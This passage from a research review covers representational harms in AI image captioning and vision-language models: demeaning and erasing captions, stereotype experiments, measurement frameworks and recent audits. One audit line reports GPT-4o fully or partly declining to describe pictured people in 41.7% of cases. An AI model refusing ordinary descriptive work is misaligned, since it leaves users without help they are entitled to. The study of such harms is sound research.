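| Demeaning words, upper bound | 977 | 2,492 | 498 to 2,492 |
| Context-specific harms | 27 | 178 | 36 to 178 |
| "Female" as a noun | 0 | 33 | 7 to 33 |

VinVL still does better on the estimate for demeaning words and on "female". For context-specific harms, its apparent lead of more than six to one could shrink to 27 against 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the upper bound for demeaning words, VinVL could have done worse than people.

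### The measures outside the main text

The main text reports results only for stereotyping and demeaning. Wang and colleagues put their measures of erasing, reifying social groups and denying self-identification in the online supplement with the other two measures of stereotyping, for a similar reason: they resemble techniques already proposed for tagging or object detection.

### Remedies

Wang and colleagues also compared the stages to help developers decide where to intervene. If the human captions contain a harm that the human labels do not, they suggest collecting new captions and retraining the system, though they warn that this takes care. If the harm appears in the system's captions, developers can work on the language model, or remove and replace words in its output. Deleting an adjective usually leaves the sentence grammatical, but deleting a noun or verb may require rewriting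 it.

Filtering by word list can itself cause harm. Some words are insults only in certain contexts or from certain speakers. The researchers' example is "twink", slang for a young gay man. A filter that blocks the word everywhere also blocks it for people who use it to describe themselves, which is a form of erasing. A filter based on this study's list would also remove "villager" and "clown" from captions where they are accurate.

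When a harm appears in the vision model's labels or in the finished captions, developers can also change either model or the way they train the system. This is useful when they cannot obtain new human labels or captions. For example, they can make the system attend to the right part of the image, rely less on misleading correlations, or handle rare categories better. Wang and colleagues also suggest making captions more varied, although they attribute VinVL's low counts of demeaning words to a lack of variety. Developers who try this would have to check whether demeaning words become more common.

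Some remedies suit only one harm. To avoid calling people animals, a system could require more confidence before it mentions an animal in a picture that also shows people, but some captions would then leave out a real dog or horse. The researchers caution against designing a remedy around a single measure without using other measures to test it. A word filter, for example, would bring the count of listed words to zero without making the system any more likely to mention the people in a picture.

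### What the authors concluded

Wang and colleagues found no particularly surprising harms. They thought this might be due to the pictures, because a dataset with no example of a situation can't show how the system would describe it. The measures also made surprises unlikely. Word lists detect only words that somebody has already judged demeaning, and the context-specific measure covers four harms chosen because they were already known.

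The researchers therefore argued that measurement should be iterative, with each round exploring other ways a harm can appear. Ideally it would involve people whom captions have harmed or could harm, which they left to future work. In their view, whether a caption is harmful depends on historical inequalities that the image doesn't show, so any measure has to make assumptions that will sometimes be wrong.

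Wang and colleagues ended by warning against measuring only what is easy to measure. Their own results illustrate the difficulty. The count of "female" as a noun is the easiest of the four measures to obtain and check, but it covers only one word. The comparison of who goes unmentioned addresses a much broader harm, but the study had too few pictures of darker-skinned people to detect a difference of one percentage point.

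## 2023 to 2026: how the approach was tested and rebuilt

In 2023, Katzman and colleagues, including Wang, Barocas, Laird and Wallach, published the full version of their workshop paper. It kept four of the five types as representational harms (reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing) and reclassified denying self-identification as an individual harm. In their account, a representational harm lowers the standing of a whole social group and so affects every member, while a tag that imposes an identity on someone wrongs that person. A pattern of such tags can still cause any of the four group harms. For example, a tagger with no tag for non-binary people erases them.

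### Five kinds of measure for every harm

Katzman and colleagues also sorted the existing measures for image tagging into five kinds and showed that each kind can measure each harm. The table gives their examples for two of the harms.

| Kind of measure | What researchers do | Demeaning | Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Look for words, pictures or pairings already judged to be problems | The available tags include racial epithets | The available tags include "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
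| Distribution | Compare how often tags occur for different groups | White people get the tag "beautiful" more often | Foods from the Global North get specific names, and others get only "food" |
| Performance | Compare accuracy across groups | The tag "human" is more accurate for white people | Tags for objects are more accurate in pictures from the Global North |
| Perturbation | Change one thing in a picture and compare the tags | "Costume" appears when researchers add a cheongsam | "Person" disappears when researchers add an assistive device |
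| Internals | Inspect what the model attends to or encodes | The model relies on facial features when it tags a person of colour "janitor" | The model ignores wheelchair users when it tags a group "people" |

Nobody can tell from a measure alone which harm a researcher had in mind, so researchers have to state it. None of the six measures in the main text of the 2022 study involved altering a picture. A perturbation test would have checked more directly whether VinVL overlooks ties on women, because researchers could change the wearer's appearance and leave the rest of the scene alone.

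### Remedies that conflict

The simplest way to stop a tagger from reifying social groups is to remove every tag that names one, but this erases the groups. Katzman and colleagues found similar conflicts. Removing the tags for a religion's artifacts prevents demeaning mistakes about them but hides the religion. When Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities. Giving Black and white football players the same mix of tags would remove a stereotype but could also deny that race has shaped their lives.

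Katzman and colleagues suggest that the intended use can partly settle such conflicts. Developers of a social media platform might remove risky tags, while developers of a tool for blind people might decide that erasing groups is worse than sometimes tagging them wrongly.

For *Understanding and evaluating harms of AI-generated image captions in political images* (2023), researchers in Munich used Microsoft's Azure service to caption 1,000 pictures from the politics pages of news outlets. One picture shows journalists displaying their wounds after Taliban fighters beat and detained them for covering a protest in Kabul. Azure captioned it "a man flexing his muscles." No list of demeaning words would catch this caption. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the study shows that such captions occur but not how often.

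### Which errors people see as stereotypes

The 2022 measures relied on the untested assumptions that researchers can recognise a stereotype and that errors which fit a stereotype do harm. Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas tested both with Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research and the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai.

Wang, Bai and colleagues first asked 80 people whether Americans stereotypically associate each of COCO's 80 object types with men, women or neither. Between 11 and 30 people judged each object. The 13 objects that a majority linked to one gender included ties as well as handbags, which 21 of 23 people associated with women. Nobody reported a stereotype for 18 objects, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards, although earlier researchers had cited the association of keyboards with men as a stereotype that a vision model amplified. Some results were close, and ovens counted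 as stereotypically female with only 12 of 23 votes.

Both stereotyping measures in the main text of the 2022 study start from a statistical association between a word and a group. The survey shows that such an association can exist without most people considering it a stereotype. Wang and colleagues had already said that a person must judge the cases, but the survey suggests that one person's judgment is not enough. Even people who agreed that an object was stereotypical gave different reasons. Their explanations for the link between women and cats included the phrase "cat lady", the use of "kitten" and "cougar" for women, and the belief that women prefer cats to dogs.

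### Whether the errors change people

The next experiment, with 600 participants, tested whether seeing stereotyped errors changes beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Each person looked at a page of search results and imagined that it came from the photo album on their own phone. There were three versions:

- Stereotyped errors: the search was for "oven". Five of the eight pictures contained an oven, and the other three were mistakes that showed women.
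- Errors against the stereotype: the search was the same, but the three mistakes showed men.
- Neutral errors: the pictures were the same as in the first version, but the search was for "bowl". This worked because every picture with an oven also contained a bowl.

The mistakes were real errors by a vision model trained on COCO. The researchers repeated the experiment with hair dryers and toothbrushes in place of ovens and bowls.

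Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, such as who uses ovens more and how competent women are, and about their attitudes, such as respect, pity and benevolent sexism. To measure behaviour, the researchers had them tag and caption pictures, work that produces much of the training data for captioning systems. If stereotyped errors led annotators to write stereotyped captions, the errors would influence later systems.

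After correcting for multiple comparisons, Wang, Bai and colleagues found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The evidence on captioning is the weakest, because the captions from the oven experiment were too noisy to interpret.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Even with all 600 people pooled, 200 in each condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, and the correction lowers that chance. Three mistakes on a single page could easily have a smaller effect than that.

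### Whether the errors feel harmful

A separate group of 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotyped errors 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones (95% interval 0.64 to 1.47). Men rated stereotyped errors 0.18 points more harmful, which was not a significant difference (−0.23 to 0.59).

In a follow-up, 300 people reported whether errors made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Both women and men now rated stereotyped errors worse than neutral ones, by 0.67 and 0.33 points respectively. They differed over errors that go against a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a man. Women rated these 0.25 points less harmful than stereotyped errors, but men rated them 0.34 points more harmful.

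Much of this difference came from things people wear. The researchers marked 13 of the 40 stereotyped objects as wearable, including lipstick and football helmets. For the other 27, women rated stereotyped errors 0.49 points worse than errors against the stereotype, and men rated the two about the same. For wearable items, the sums of the paper's coefficients show that men rated errors against the stereotype about 0.97 points worse than stereotyped errors, and women rated them about 0.20 points worse. This analysis was exploratory, so the results need to be confirmed in a new sample.

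Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the men's reaction reflects anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give it less weight. They conclude that reports of harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix. The difficulty is that they accept women's ratings as evidence of harm but discount some of the men's. They can defend this with the definition of stereotyping, which requires a belief that supports a harmful social hierarchy. But then which errors matter depends on the judgment about hierarchy, and the ratings only supplement it.

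### A definition the experiment did not confirm

The experiment with 600 people did not find the effect on beliefs and feelings that Wang and colleagues had made part of their definition of representational harms in 2022. Wang, Bai and colleagues say the effects are probably too slow and diffuse for a survey experiment to detect, because people encounter the same stereotypes throughout their lives. They recommend long-term observational studies.

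The reply is plausible because earlier experiments with image search had found very small changes in beliefs about how many women work in certain occupations. But the same reply could explain away any other null result, so it isn't evidence that the effects exist. The experiment used search results about gender, and captions or racial stereotypes could work differently.

Another response is to change the definition of representational harm. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) object that most definitions cover only outward behaviour and are based on the assumption that people who see a negative association come to accept it. They would also count potentially harmful changes in thought and emotion, such as stress or social anxiety, which psychologists can already measure with questionnaires. The distress that women reported could then be a representational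 harm even if nobody's beliefs about women changed, but so could the men's distress about lipstick.

### Four levels of measurement

Barocas, Wang and Hanna Wallach returned to the problem of definitions with a larger group. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that has four levels:

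1. The background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term.
2. The systematized concept, an explicit definition that says what researchers will measure and why.
3. The measurement instruments, such as word lists, classifiers or instructions for annotators.
4. The measurements themselves.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They would then use research in linguistics and psychology to list patterns that demean a group, such as equating its members with animals or with a disease, and define the measurement as the number of times these patterns occur. They would decide who should count the patterns, and with what instructions, only after that. They would look for evidence of validity at each level. For example, a disabled person might point out that the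 list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. The 2022 count of demeaning words partly fits that description:

| Level | In the 2022 study | What remained implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Casting a social group as lower in status or less deserving of respect | Whose view of respect applies |
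| Systematized concept | No definition separate from the word lists | Which groups count, and whether insulting one person demeans a group |
| Instruments | Two word lists, WordNet's word senses and three counting rules | Why "unsafe" nouns and "judgment" adjectives should stand for disrespect |
| Measurements | The number of captions with a listed word | Whether "villager" should count as much as a slur |

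Because the second level was missing, the lists served as the definition, although other researchers had made them for other purposes. Without an explicit definition, some errors are hard to diagnose. For example, the instrument is wrong to count a caption that calls an actual clown a "clown" if the concept covers only insults, but right if it includes any undignified description. The measure of "female" as a noun comes closer to the framework, since Wang and colleagues named a linguistic pattern and explained why it is demeaning.

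Researchers who use the framework still have to choose a definition themselves. The framework's main practical advantage is that people who cannot read code can dispute a written definition.

### Behaviour and its effects

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), again including Wallach, wrote definitions of this kind for text from language models. They start from J. L. Austin's theory that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and one effect may be that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues likewise treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does with words. They define the harm as the effect of these acts, namely further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy.

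On this view, counting words in captions measures the system's behaviour, and studying their effects on people requires other methods. But Corvi and colleagues also hold that entrenchment occurs as soon as the system produces the words, whether or not anyone's beliefs change. An experiment that found no change in beliefs therefore would not show that entrenchment had not occurred.

Corvi and colleagues divide the three behaviours into dozens of patterns. One is equating people with children, which would cover two of the harms the 2022 study looked for, calling Black men "boys" and women "girls". Katzman and colleagues wrote that denying self-identification can lead to stereotyping, demeaning and erasing, but Corvi and colleagues regard this denial as a consequence of describing people as members of groups, and reification as a consequence of the three behaviours.

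### Asking other people about the definition

The 2022 study left involving affected people to future work. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops in New York where 23 people reviewed Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure. Participants described their own experiences and gave examples before seeing the definition, and most of what they said fitted it. They gave no examples of some patterns, such as advocating a group's exclusion, but agreed that these were erasure when shown the list. That agreement is weaker evidence than their own examples, since people may simply accept an expert's list.

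They also found problems with the definition's boundaries. Many thought that "No straight people are allowed here" was harmful but did not erase anyone, because straight people are the dominant group. The largest gap concerned repetition. In one scenario, a system always wrote love stories about heterosexual couples. No single story erases anyone, but participants saw erasure in the pattern, which a definition based on individual statements can miss. Such a definition can also miss the pattern when captions leave out one group more often than another.

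The workshop participants were adults with experience with online media or AI, and about half used AI professionally. The workshops therefore tested whether the definition makes sense to a varied group, but did not focus on the people most at risk of erasure.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, list six things that researchers must specify before they can say that erasure has occurred. Their own example is a news summary that says a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", when it could have said that police shot him. The caption of the Kabul journalists also shows how the six parts work:

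- Target: the violence that the journalists suffered.
- Object of analysis: the caption.
- Background conditions: a wider pattern that the caption should not repeat, such as playing down attacks on the press.
- Base knowledge: what the caption ought to reflect. The wounds are visible, but the men's profession may not be.
- Alternative: a better caption, such as "two men show their wounds".
- De-emphasis: the caption mentions the pose and omits the wounds.

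A system's base knowledge limits what critics can reasonably demand of it. A system given only the picture has no information about the protest. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that the papers rarely specified a better alternative.

### Whether anyone uses the measures

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models, mostly at large companies and start-ups. All had rejected some public measures, and at most one or two used any given measure. They doubted that the measures captured the intended harm or suited their product. Half were uncomfortable with public test data because a model may have trained on it, which is also a risk with COCO.

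One interviewee asked about a score, "when will this number become problematic?" Several interviewees gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to reduce. Few of the people the researchers approached agreed to an interview, so the study shows what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common they are.

### Audits of newer models

Vision-language models can describe a picture in response to a written request. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested 15 such models on 200 synthetic pictures of people. Each model described every picture once after a neutral request, then nine times after requests saying the person may have a certain kind of disability. In the paper's illustration, a person working in a tidy office is described as "seemingly withdrawn and tense" when the request mentions mental health.

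A language model compared the descriptions and judged how often the disability version added claims without visible evidence. The rate ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B, with a median of 40.9%. But GPT-4o fully or partly declined to describe the person in 41.7% of cases. Stereotypes were less common, at 10.3% or below for every model.

The requests encouraged the models to speculate, so the rates show how models respond to a hint about disability, not how they caption a picture without such a hint. The judging model received only the text, so it could not check either description against the picture.

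*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

The researchers then told the models to answer "male" or "female". All four labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only one of the 15 occupations that the models consistently labelled female. Measurements inside the models showed that female associations strengthened until the middle layers and then weakened before the output, while male associations kept strengthening.

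Counting gendered words in ordinary descriptions would have found almost nothing in three of these models. The guesses look more like erasure, since the models default to men even in jobs that women mostly do. The usual account of stereotyping doesn't fit, because calling a hairdresser male goes against the stereotype.
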